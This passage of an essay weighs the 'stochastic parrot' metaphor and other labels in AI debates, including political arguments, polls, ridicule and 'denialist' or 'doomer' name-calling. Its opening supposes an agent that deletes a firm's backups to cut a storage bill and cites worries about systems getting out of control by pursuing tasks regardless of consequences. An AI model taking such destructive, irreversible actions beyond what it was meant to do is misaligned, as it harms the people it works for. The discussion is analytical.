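An agent that acts through tools is a better test. Suppose a small firm tells an agent to cut its online storage bill by a third. The model lists the files by cost, finds that the backups are the most expensive, and writes a command to delete them. The software runs the command, and the bill falls by 40 percent. A month later a laptop breaks, and the firm can't restore its files. They would be lost whether or not the model understood the word "backup". It would have helped the firm to know that the agent had permission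 to delete backups, but not to know that the model writes one token at a time.

Kempt and Lavie worry about such cases, which they call execution plans. They argue that a system could get out of control without ill intent or a hidden agenda, by pursuing the task someone gave it whatever the consequences. They also describe models that reason in shortcuts people can't read, which would make their plans harder to predict. So even if a model's words lack grounding or communicative intent, that is no reason to feel safe. The claim that a model only copies is false as a general account of what models do, though it would be more reassuring if it were true.

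Harm can also come from systems that work badly. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, Salvaggio (2026) calls programs "slopware" when AI produces them faster than anyone can properly review them. Slopware does damage through negligence rather than malice. In one of his examples, a man's household finance calculator contains a fixed value that suits him but leads to overdraft fees when a single mother uses it. In another, a town's program for scheduling rubbish collection sends requests to a spreadsheet that it deletes every night. A low opinion of the model would have been useful here, since an official who thought of it as a parrot might have tested the program first.

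Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the pause letter also cited, applies the point to much larger dangers. Fox Business reports her view that AI could worsen the risks of nuclear war and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence, because it could influence decisions about them. If she is right, even someone who cares only about catastrophes can't ignore a system because it is unintelligent.

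Salvaggio later turned to the word "rogue", which people use for agents that do something their operators didn't want. In Cybernetic Forests' *A Critical Vocabulary FOR Artificial Intelligence*, he objects to "the system from nowhere", a way of talking that encourages us to imagine AI without people. In the storage example, "the agent went rogue" would leave out the manager who gave it permission and the company that sold it. But the agent could still delete files even if we named them, so the firm needs both an accountable manager and better controls.

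### Has the left talked itself out of the subject?

In *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in February 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans argues that the dismissive view has already done political damage. He claims that left-wing intellectuals treat AI as something to hate, mock and ignore, and so have ceded the debate to the right. He blames what he calls the autocomplete view, which he traces to Bender. His examples include the writer Cory Doctorow, who called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", and passages from *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*.

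According to Kagan-Kans, people who hold this view have to explain why companies are investing trillions in a word guesser, and they call it a con. If AI is a con, there is nothing to regulate or prepare for, and the left only has to wait for the bubble to burst. He quotes a prediction in *n+1*, from autumn 2025, that AI's improvement was already slowing and would stall, but three much stronger models came out within weeks.

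He compares this with an old argument that carbon dioxide can't matter much to the climate because it makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere. That argument fails because carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation in ways that nitrogen and oxygen can't. In both cases, he argues, people mistake a description of a mechanism for proof that its effects are small. The comparison is fair when someone concludes that a language model will change nothing because it predicts the next token.

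Kagan-Kans is less convincing about jobs. Doctorow says that bosses are firing productive workers and replacing them with "janky AI", and Kagan-Kans finds it absurd to fear replacement by something that can't do the work. But a manager can replace a good worker with a bad machine because the machine is cheaper, as with automated telephone menus. The worker loses the job and the customers get worse service. Here Kagan-Kans assumes, like Aaronson, that a technology has to work well to do harm.

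The angriest reply came from Gita Jackson, in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*. Jackson writes that leftists love high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines, and that they ask whether AI improves their lives and livelihoods. Jackson thinks that so far it hasn't for anyone who doesn't stand to get rich from it. Jackson also defends the Luddites, the English workers who attacked machines in the 19th century, as skilled people who understood that technology could be used to exploit them.

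Jackson insists that next-token prediction is "exactly as simple as it sounds", and doesn't accept that it becomes more impressive when a computer does it billions of times. This supports Kagan-Kans's claim that the autocomplete view is common on the left, but not his claim that people who hold it have nothing to say about AI. Jackson's objection to exploitation would be just as strong if language models could reason. The technical argument is weaker, because it commits the redescription fallacy.

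Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites, disputes the political claim in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He points to polls in which Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, local campaigns against data centres, and majority support for proposed AI laws in New York, Colorado and California. He also cites the 2023 strikes by actors and screenwriters, which were partly meant to stop executives from using AI against them and won wide public support. He credits left-liberal critics with much of this, but admits that the heads of AI companies have helped by talking about automating the world's jobs.

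Merchant and Kagan-Kans are partly discussing different people. Kagan-Kans writes mainly about intellectuals and says that left-wing politicians do better, naming Bernie Sanders and Alex Bores, a New York legislator whose constituents tell him they are worried about what AI can do. Merchant writes about workers, campaigners and voters. *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, a July 2026 podcast (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), covers Merchant's interviews with hundreds of workers whose jobs AI had disrupted. Merchant sees bosses using a new technology as leverage to weaken workers, as they did in the Industrial Revolution.

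A person can win support for limits on AI and still be unprepared for how capable it becomes. A ban on new data centres, for example, wouldn't settle which decisions a hospital may leave to an AI agent. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy calls Merchant's rebuttal persuasive but mostly sides with those who say the left risks losing the political battle.

### Polls and impressions

Merchant has better evidence about public opinion than Kagan-Kans does. In a June 2026 poll reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), 49 percent of people supported a moratorium on building data centres and 16 percent opposed one. Only 8 percent of those who opposed data centres knew of one near their home, so most of the opposition did not come from neighbours.

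The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that people's opposition to a data centre in their own area had risen by 12 points since March, while their views on regulating AI had hardly changed. Its respondents expected AI to do more good than harm in only one of 13 areas, medical research. Data Center Watch, cited by Brookings, counted 75 projects worth $130 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025.

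These figures are evidence against the idea that Americans have been lulled into ignoring AI. But they don't show that dismissive labels are harmless, because nobody knows how much people would worry if they had never heard the labels. Many may not have heard them, since parrots and autocomplete did not form a group among the thousands of metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected. People can also oppose a data centre because of its water use or its effect on electricity prices, whatever they think of chatbots.

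Kagan-Kans cites one survey, by the American Association of Political Consultants, in which 44 percent of Republican consultants used AI daily for work, compared with 28 percent of Democratic ones. The survey doesn't show that the autocomplete view caused this difference. Democratic consultants might avoid AI because they object to its effect on jobs, or because their clients do.

Both sides also guess at each other's motives, without offering a way to check. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks that admitting AI's importance would upset the left's picture of the technology industry as superficial and the people in it as thieves. Merchant wonders whether those who call the left ignorant about AI want to change the terms of the debate.

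The table separates the measured claims from the others.

| Claim | Who makes it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The parrot metaphor reduces demand for regulation | Kempt and Lavie | Argument, with no data |
| The autocomplete view dominates left-wing intellectual life | Kagan-Kans | Quotations he chose, with no count of how typical they are |
| Republican consultants use AI more than Democratic ones | Kagan-Kans | A survey |
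| Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI | Merchant | Polls |
| Left-liberal critics caused much of that concern | Merchant | Impression, supported by examples of strikes and campaigns |
| The left denies AI's power to protect its view of the industry | Ball | A guess about motives |

### Should critics keep the phrase?

Some people who want action on AI's harms think the parrot label makes that harder to achieve. The blogger segyges agrees with the ethical concerns of the 2021 paper but argues that the label "hamstrings AI ethics as a field". One reason is that if campaigners say language models are never useful, anyone who has used one for long will stop believing them, perhaps about the environment and workers' rights too.

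The other reason is that many harms occur because the models work. Students can hand in generated essays only because the essays are often good enough. Segyges also cites the Chinese government's use of language models in minority languages to tighten surveillance of ethnic minorities. He argues that whether similar surveillance in the United States matters depends on whether it can ever work. The general point is right, but this last claim goes too far, because surveillance that fails can also do harm. Scientific American lists wrongful arrests among the existing dangers of AI, and a person arrested after a false match is harmed because the system was wrong.

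A statement from FAccT, the conference that published the parrots paper, avoids the problem by asking for policy on the harms of AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability". The more than 250 researchers who signed it can therefore campaign against both a bad benefits calculator and a very capable agent without first settling whether either understands anything.

Salvaggio reached a similar position while defending the phrase. In February 2026 he wrote that "the frame holds", but described agents as parrots stacked into a flock, with errors harder to trace and responsibility harder to assign. He later explained in Cybernetic Forests that he had become reluctant to use the parrot metaphor for agents after defending it to a room of agent designers in San Francisco. He concluded that people often stop listening once they hear "stochastic parrots". This fits segyges' point about credibility,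 though it rests on one person's impression of an unusually hostile audience.

He also asks why a critic would try to persuade someone who has a use for Claude Code that it doesn't work. That person may be willing to hear about hidden labour or environmental harm, and an argument about usefulness wastes the opportunity. Salvaggio says that expert criticism of language models never depended on the models being useless. This is true of complaints about stolen data or exploited workers, but less so when critics weigh harms against benefits, as the 2021 paper does in its discussion of who bears the harm from training emissions. The same emissions are easier to justify for a model that helps to find a new medicine than for one that writes unwanted advertisements.

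Bender did not welcome his decision to drop the metaphor. She told him that the hostility to it was "not unrelated to misogyny", and he agreed. She accepted that anyone may use or drop a metaphor, but asked him to think about the privilege that let him escape the abuse this one attracts. When he wrote that critics could make their case without denying what the models do, she took him to mean that she and her coauthors did deny it, and asked what he thought the models could do. He answered that they generate text, code or images that are sometimes what people asked for.

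Ray and Guest, by contrast, defend a precise use of the phrase, to identify what people lose when they hand their thinking to a machine. They are especially concerned about paid and unpaid work traditionally done by women, and argue that treating AI as infrastructure makes the loss of such work seem natural. Improving the models would not address this criticism, because a student who lets a chatbot write her essay misses the practice even if the essay is excellent. But this use of the phrase depends on people listening to the explanation, and those Salvaggio met in San Francisco often considered only the name.

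## Whether the ridicule is fair, and the labels used against critics

People who dislike the phrase "stochastic parrot" often object to its tone as much as its accuracy. They complain that it substitutes a joke for an argument, that people repeat it to show which side they are on, and that it slights the researchers who built the models. Critics of the AI companies answer that ridicule is fair against opponents with far more money. Some admirers of AI have started calling these critics "denialists", which the critics also consider unfair.

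### A flag or an argument

*On the Dangers of Overused AI Metaphors* makes the complaint even though its author leans towards the people who use the parrot phrase and thinks it far-fetched to compare ChatGPT with a human brain. After two years of seeing "stochastic parrot" everywhere, he concluded that it had become "a symbol—like a flag—not an argument". He finds the same fault in the other camp, where people call the brain a "glorified surprise minimizer" or ChatGPT an e-bike for the mind. Each comparison may contain some truth, but he has seen people on social media use them against each other as if they settled the matter. He asks only that anyone who uses such a comparison explain, at least occasionally, where it stops applying.

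The political scientist Yascha Mounk is harsher in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*. He calls the parrot label "dismissive sloganeering" built on a half-understood technical fact, that models predict what comes next. He accepts the fact but argues that a machine that does weeks of skilled work in a moment will change the world regardless of how it does it. Mounk also uses ridicule himself. He compares people who dwell on the remaining faults to a man at a circus who watches an acrobat cross the high wire on a unicycle, juggling seven flaming torches and playing a virtuoso piece on the violin, and says, "Paganini, he isn't."

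The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, replied that the phrase "isn't a slogan, it's a theory with consequences". If models only imitate text statistically, he argues, it will be hard to interpret their output or hold anyone accountable for it. He also writes that it doesn't matter what the models can do, because the phrase describes how they work. But a few lines later he reports that a 1978 games console beat ChatGPT at chess, and attributes the defeat to ChatGPT's inability to reason. He can't use that failure as evidence for the theory if he doesn't let successes count against it.

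The complaint that these labels slight people's work is weaker. Engineers may well feel insulted by "parrot", as LeCun did by "alchemy", but nobody would expect a reviewer to spare a rickety bridge because its engineers had worked hard on it. The complaint is fair only if the criticism is wrong, so it depends on the technical claims.

### Ridicule as praxis

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who directs research at DAIR, defend mockery as a method, which they call "ridicule as praxis" (praxis means theory put into practice). On their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, they look for the worst examples of AI hype and "pop it with the sharpest needles we can find". In This Is Hell's *Recognizing AI Hype and How People Can Fight Back* (2025), they argue that hype makes the products seem better than they are, so critics have to show that the technology is "mid", slang for mediocre,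 that it relies on stolen work and exploited labour, and that it emits a great deal of carbon.

Their book, *The AI Con*, has the same tone. Hendrix (2025) introduces it in *Taking on the AI Con* by quoting a *Guardian* reviewer's description, "refreshingly sarcastic". *New Scientist* called it one-sided in a headline.

The best argument for ridicule is that the two sides have very unequal means. Bender's encyclopedia article cites an estimate that global investment in AI reached $252.3 billion in 2024. Investment on that scale gives a lot of people a reason to keep the public impressed, even though it isn't an advertising budget. A joke costs nothing to make, and people pass it on for free. Ridicule can also answer some claims better than argument does. If a company announces that its product will soon cure all disease, critics can laugh at the announcement without treating it as a serious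 forecast, as they would by patiently rebutting it.

Bender is fond of a proposal by a former member of the Italian parliament to rename AI "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", or SALAMI (Weil 2023, *You Are Not a Parrot*). People would then have to ask whether this SALAMI is intelligent or deserves human rights. The joke contains an argument, because removing the word "intelligence", which suggests the answer, lets us see whether the question still sounds sensible. But that doesn't answer the question. "Can this SALAMI write a novel?" sounds just as silly, but a reader could find out by looking at what the program writes.

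Whether ridicule works is a separate question from whether it is fair. In *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)*, 404 Media promises to explain why ridicule keeps the claims of big technology companies in check. The technologist Anil Dash, quoted by Willison (2025), agrees with the substance of nearly every common criticism of AI but says that competing to make the criticism as scathing as possible "has done zero to slow down adoption". He points out that people choose to download AI apps, which are at the top of nearly every app store. Dash and 404 Media could both be right, since people may laugh at a company's promises and still use its product, but neither measures the effect of ridicule.

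Some people on the critics' side also have doubts about dismissive labels. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, write that calling AI a con, a bubble or a hoax is "dangerously inadequate". One harm they list is governments revoking visas because an AI tool flagged something a person said, and hearing that the tool is mediocre wouldn't help that person.

### Who else gets hit?

Ridicule of a company is fairer if it leaves out people who merely use the product. Suppose a firm advertises its chatbot as an expert in everything, and a comedian reads out the slogan, followed by an answer in which the chatbot recommends a book that doesn't exist. A teacher who uses the chatbot to write vocabulary quizzes can laugh along, because she never believed the slogan. If the comedian then adds that anyone who uses the chatbot has given up thinking, the joke becomes about the teacher, even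 though the invented book is no evidence about her quizzes.

The SALAMI joke passes this test, since it mocks only the people who chose the name "AI". "The emperor has no clothes" is fair to only some of the people it mocks. In Hans Christian Andersen's story, the courtiers and townspeople pretend to see the clothes because they are afraid of looking stupid. The comparison fits an investor who praises a product he doesn't understand, but it's unfair to the teacher, who has read the quizzes and knows what she is getting.

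"Con" also implies that the customer has been fooled. According to Horgan, in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, Bender and Hanna use the word to mean "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". Somebody who bought a chatbot because an advertisement promised reliable legal advice may have been fooled, but the teacher hasn't been, at least about her quizzes, and she may reasonably resent the suggestion.

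The quarrel between deBoer and Mounk shows how easily an argument about whether people overrate chatbots can turn into an accusation about how someone does his job. Mounk had criticised the *New Yorker* writer Jia Tolentino, who finds AI "frankly gross" and has never used ChatGPT. deBoer wrote that he suspected Mounk of leaving most of his writing to language models and feeling judged by people who didn't. Mounk called this libellous. deBoer then added a note to his essay accepting that Mounk does not use the models this way, though he still thought it a natural guess.

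Mounk fails the same test in reverse. He compares Tolentino to a reactionary 19th-century priest who denounces the railways as the devil's work and boasts of never having ridden on one. But the complaints he quotes from her are mostly about bias, loneliness and dependence. Someone can have those worries about a machine that works well, and can decline to use it without claiming that it doesn't work.

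Other names refer to people from the start. When Bender announced an article on human-like language for AI, she wrote of "boosters and AGI-cult members" spreading nonsense about artificial minds. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do whatever people can. In the podcast's description for 16 November 2026, Bender and Hanna refer to "'AI safety' grifters". *Media*, Bender's list of her press coverage, includes a *Mail & Guardian* headline from August 2025 that dismisses "botlickers".

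The defence of ridicule as a weapon against rich companies doesn't justify ridiculing a student who believes that AGI is coming. The student has nothing to sell, and may be right or wrong without belonging to a cult. Calling someone a "grifter" is different because it is a factual charge that they are getting money by deceit. Anyone who uses the word should be able to say who is deceiving people, how they are doing it and what money they get from it.

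### "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u"

Mounk then contrasts language models with Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov at chess, which calculated millions of possible continuations. He says a language model predicts from past games which move feels right, which is closer to how Kasparov played. The reliance on prediction that earned chatbots the name "stochastic parrot" might therefore make them more like people.

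Sam Altman had already made the comparison on 4 December 2022, four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when he tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender told Weil that people make this comparison "ridiculously frequently". She thinks they want so badly to believe that language models are intelligent that they take themselves as the point of reference and "devalue that to match what the language model can do". In her encyclopedia article, she also attributes a commercial motive to Altman. She writes that the phrase undermined his claim to be creating artificial intelligence, so he tried to defuse it by asserting that people do something similar.

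The tweet offers no evidence for this similarity. *On the Dangers of Overused AI Metaphors* calls the claim unfalsifiable and complains that a man with 1.4 million followers had made the question look settled. One reader tried to supply evidence by taking turns with ChatGPT to write a text one word at a time, saying aloud which word he expected from it next. By his own count he was right more than 70 percent of the time, and he concluded that he was a stochastic parrot too, roughly as good as GPT-2. The essay's author replied in the comments on The Algorithmic Bridge that people do sometimes repeat sentences they don't understand, but can also go beyond that. The experiment shows that a person can predict a chatbot's words, but not that he chooses his own words the same way.

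Mollema and Wachter (2025), in *i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u*, ask whether describing people in terms borrowed from AI is metaphor or conceptual engineering, the deliberate changing of a concept. If the tweet quoted in the title is a metaphor, readers are meant to look for a likeness between people and chatbots, and may find only a slight one. If it is conceptual engineering, it resembles Stevenson's persuasive definitions, because it broadens the meaning of "parrot" to include everybody.

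Bender's reply is part of a larger argument about dehumanisation that she set out in a lecture in February 2026. Her working definition covers failing to perceive another human as fully human, acting in a way that expresses or implies this, and being the target of either. By "fully human" she means having all human rights, having an inner life and a point of view as much as anybody else, and being welcome as one's full self.

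She connects this to what Alexis Baria and Keith Cross call the computational metaphor, in which neuroscientists describe the brain as a computer and technology companies describe the computer as a brain. Baria and Cross object that the metaphor makes the mind seem simpler than it is and credits the computer with "more wisdom than is due". They also think that it supports ranking people by a narrow idea of intelligence that values reason over emotion. Bender quotes a similar warning from 1985 by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. He thought that people who talk about machines as if they were human also tend to talk about humans as if they were machines. His example was writing on computer-assisted learning, which seemed to him to reduce education to training a dog's reflexes.

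Bender gives a more recent case, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where clients pay people small sums for tasks such as labelling pictures. In 2010 researchers praised it for letting an algorithm use "human computation as a function call". (A function call is an instruction in a program that runs another part of the program.) The clients see the workers as ID numbers. Mechanical language and poor treatment do go together here, but it is less clear that the language causes the treatment, since low pay and insecure work would harm these people however anyone described them.

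The usual objection is that comparing mechanisms doesn't imply a judgment of worth. A doctor can call the heart a pump, and a scientist can study whether the brain works by prediction, without thinking less of anyone. After a lecture in Toronto, a man in the audience told Bender that he wanted to separate the biological category "human" from whatever deserves moral respect. She answered that everyone who is human deserves a certain respect "by virtue of being human". The man replied that perhaps every human does deserve it, but not because of their species.

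Bender's answer supports the objection, because if people deserve respect simply for being human, no discovery about how they produce sentences can reduce the respect they deserve. Her case against the tweet is stronger when it concerns inner life. She uses "stochastic parrot" to mean something without an inner life, and calling a person that denies part of what she counts as full humanity. Altman probably meant that people also work by prediction and still have rich minds. On that reading, the tweet demeans nobody, but it also makes the phrase a harmless remark about ChatGPT, which would have suited OpenAI.

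It also matters that Altman included everybody. A manager who calls only his call-centre staff parrots ranks some people below others, which is much closer to the cases that worry Baria and Cross. Bender has made it a rule not to talk with people who won't "posit my humanity as an axiom". That is a reasonable condition for a conversation, and a person can accept it and still want to know how much of human speech is prediction.

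### "Denialist" and "doomer"

Mounk sorts "AI denialism" into three claims: that AI is incompetent, that it is merely a stochastic parrot, and that it will have little effect on the economy. Louis Rosenberg, who runs Unanimous AI, explains denial psychologically in VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*. He writes that denial is the first stage of grief, and that people are grieving because humans may soon lose their "cognitive supremacy". In his view, this is why they tell themselves that AI is a bubble and call its output "slop".

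In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, the lawyer Richard Stevens answers another essay by Rosenberg that uses the same theory. He accuses Rosenberg of confusing denialism, the rejection of established facts despite overwhelming proof, with denial, a common reaction to unwelcome news. By moving from one to the other, Rosenberg makes a disagreement look like a disorder. Stevens calls this poisoning the well because it prejudices readers against the critics before they hear the criticism. He also notes that Rosenberg names none of the people he diagnoses.

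Stevens allows that some claims would deserve the label, such as "AI systems never improve". Mounk's first kind comes closest to his definition, because anyone can test whether a chatbot translates a letter properly. The parrot label fits less well, since Mounk himself says that it is rooted in "an uncontested truth" about how the models work. Someone who draws a bad conclusion from a truth has made a mistake in reasoning, and the way to correct it is to point out the bad step.

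Forecasts are a different case, because nobody can deny something that hasn't happened yet. Rosenberg complained about pundits who said that AI progress had hit a wall. The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 show that he was right, but the pundits had made a wrong forecast rather than denied a fact. Some of Rosenberg's own evidence was also poor. To show that AI wasn't a bubble, he cited a Deloitte survey in which 85 percent of organisations had increased their spending on AI in 2025, but spending also rises in a bubble.

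Critics of this diagnosis also diagnose their opponents. deBoer thinks the hope that AI will deliver us is "fundamentally emotional, not intellectual". He compares believers to the many groups in history that expected the world to end, and pictures Mounk pacing around a cell and muttering to himself. On the other side, May, in *Why smart people make weak arguments*, attributes criticism of AI to the anxiety and anger of intellectuals, who grab "whatever intellectual weapons are at hand".

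These labels may all describe some people's motives accurately, but that makes little difference to whether those people's arguments are sound. An accountant who hates her employer may still be right that money is missing. Her hatred is a good reason to check the books, which will show whether she is right. People on both sides have strong feelings and often money at stake, so dismissing every argument with a motive behind it would leave few to consider.

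Critics can be labelled more fairly, for example by what they believe. Willison, in *Who and what comprise AI skepticism*, quotes a classification that does this. It lists him among the "Technical AI Skeptics", who think the abilities and limits of AI are worth understanding and enjoy finding its odd failures. He was happy with the description. An opponent who uses a label the critic would accept still has to answer what the critic believes.

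"Doomer", a name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, has some of the same faults as "denialist". In April 2024 Ars Technica ran the headline "Feds appoint 'AI doomer' to run US AI safety institute". The appointee was Paul Christiano, who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. The headline labelled him by his expectations about the future and left out his qualifications. The word is also vague. It covers both someone who thinks catastrophe has a one in ten chance and someone who thinks it is certain, and these two would probably want different policies.

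West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) uses a similar name and calls the quarrel between doomsters and optimists "sectarian", since both groups expect enormous changes soon. That may describe well where the ideas found an audience, but calling people a sect doesn't help to answer whether the changes are coming.

### Names that flatter the machine

Some names make a program sound better than it is. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who called these names "wishful mnemonics" in 1976. A mnemonic here is a name a programmer gives a piece of code to remember what it does. If a researcher calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND", McDermott wrote, he is "merely begging the question" until he has shown that it understands anything, and he may mislead himself most of all. McDermott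 said the researcher should call it "G0034" instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands.

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, shows why this is useful. It imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules. One rule swapped the pronouns in a statement and put a stock phrase in front, so that "You hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you?" Another looked for the word "everybody" and answered "Who in particular are you thinking of?" If the program's listing had a line called UNDERSTAND PATIENT, a visitor might believe it. If the line were called G0034, he would have to read the rules, and would find nothing in them about patients. Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to draw that conclusion. But Bender recounts that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to the program. So a plain name for the code is not enough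 if the program talks like a person.

Bender regards "artificial intelligence" as the most successful name of this kind. She has long called it a marketing term, partly because using one name for many technologies lets each benefit from the others' reputation. People hear that AI can fold proteins, play chess and hold a conversation, and imagine a single flexible mind that does all three. She writes that these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose. That is true of protein folding systems and the programs that beat chess champions, but less true of chatbots, since one model can now translate a contract, write a program and explain a joke. Still, people can't tell from the name "AI" which of these things a product can do.

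Bender and Inie extend the case to ordinary verbs and nouns. They object to saying that a model "thinks", "hallucinates" or "lies", that it has "reasoning capabilities", or that a person "asked" it something. They also object to sentences that present the program as the one acting, such as "ChatGPT helps the students", because these leave out the people who build and use it. They propose describing who uses a system and for what. They would say what a model is "good for" rather than what it is "good at", which suggests a skill. "ChatGPT helps the students" might become "the students use ChatGPT to produce first drafts", which is longer but more informative because it mentions the drafts.

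The remedy works less well for actions that nobody wanted. When the agent in the earlier example deleted a firm's backups, no one was using it for that, and the firm needed to know beforehand what the agent could do. People who test a model before its release have the same difficulty, because they want to know whether it can find security holes, whatever its buyers intend. Saying that a crane can lift ten tonnes doesn't suggest that it has a mind, and "can" seems just as safe for a model.

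Bender and Inie call human-like framing "misleading at best, deadly at worst". The experiments on wording give little support to the idea that changing a few words greatly affects what people believe. But those experiments lasted only minutes, and some people spend hours a day talking to chatbots that use the first person.

The word "hallucination" describes a fault but still flatters the model. Bender objects that a program perceives nothing, and Deep Context's *Metaphors We AI By* adds that the word implies a "sane" version of the AI that knows the truth and is having a bad day. It suggests comparing the chatbot to an improv actor instead, who accepts whatever a partner says and builds on it. If the comparison holds, a chatbot will often go along with a false premise, and deBoer's essay contains an example. He asked ChatGPT about two contestants on an old television show, neither of whom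 had been on it, and it confirmed his mistake. But the improv comparison is also too generous, because an actor knows that the scene isn't real.

### One standard for both

McDermott's rule applies to dismissive names as well as flattering ones. A researcher who named a program's main loop "PARROT" would be begging the question as much as one who named it "UNDERSTAND". We can test any such name by replacing it with the plainest phrase that keeps the facts, then asking what else the name leads people to expect and checking whether it's true.

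Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) tests its author's view that human learning is a better metaphor for deep learning than statistics is. If so, models should benefit greatly from a curriculum that starts with easy material, as children do, but he says he has yet to see a convincing demonstration of this. He keeps the metaphor but no longer assumes that everything true of pupils is true of models.

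"Reasoning" and "stochastic parrot" are good terms to test by restating them in plain words. A "reasoning" model writes out its working before it answers, after training that rewarded correct results. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that draws each token according to probabilities it learned in training.

| Name | What it leads people to expect | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| reasoning | It can solve problems that nobody has solved before | Yes, for the best systems |
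| reasoning | It will do as well when someone alters a familiar problem | Often not; in Kai Yan and colleagues' tests, leading models often solved the familiar version instead |
| reasoning | Its explanation describes how it got the answer | Not always, as Claude's account of its own addition showed |
| stochastic parrot | It can only repeat what it has read | No, though it can recite long passages |
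| stochastic parrot | It may be fluent and wrong | Yes |
| stochastic parrot | It means nothing by what it writes | Disputed |

"Reasoning" and "stochastic parrot" are both accurate in one important respect and misleading in another. A lawyer who hears that a model reasons may assume it noticed the one unusual clause in a contract when it didn't. An official who thinks of the model as a stochastic parrot may not expect it to find a new way into the city's computers.

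A critic might answer that the two errors don't deserve equal treatment, because companies make money from flattering names and have far more means to spread them. That is a good reason to check flattering names first and more often, but belittling names should still have to pass the same check, because the lawyer and the official both need to know what the model can do.
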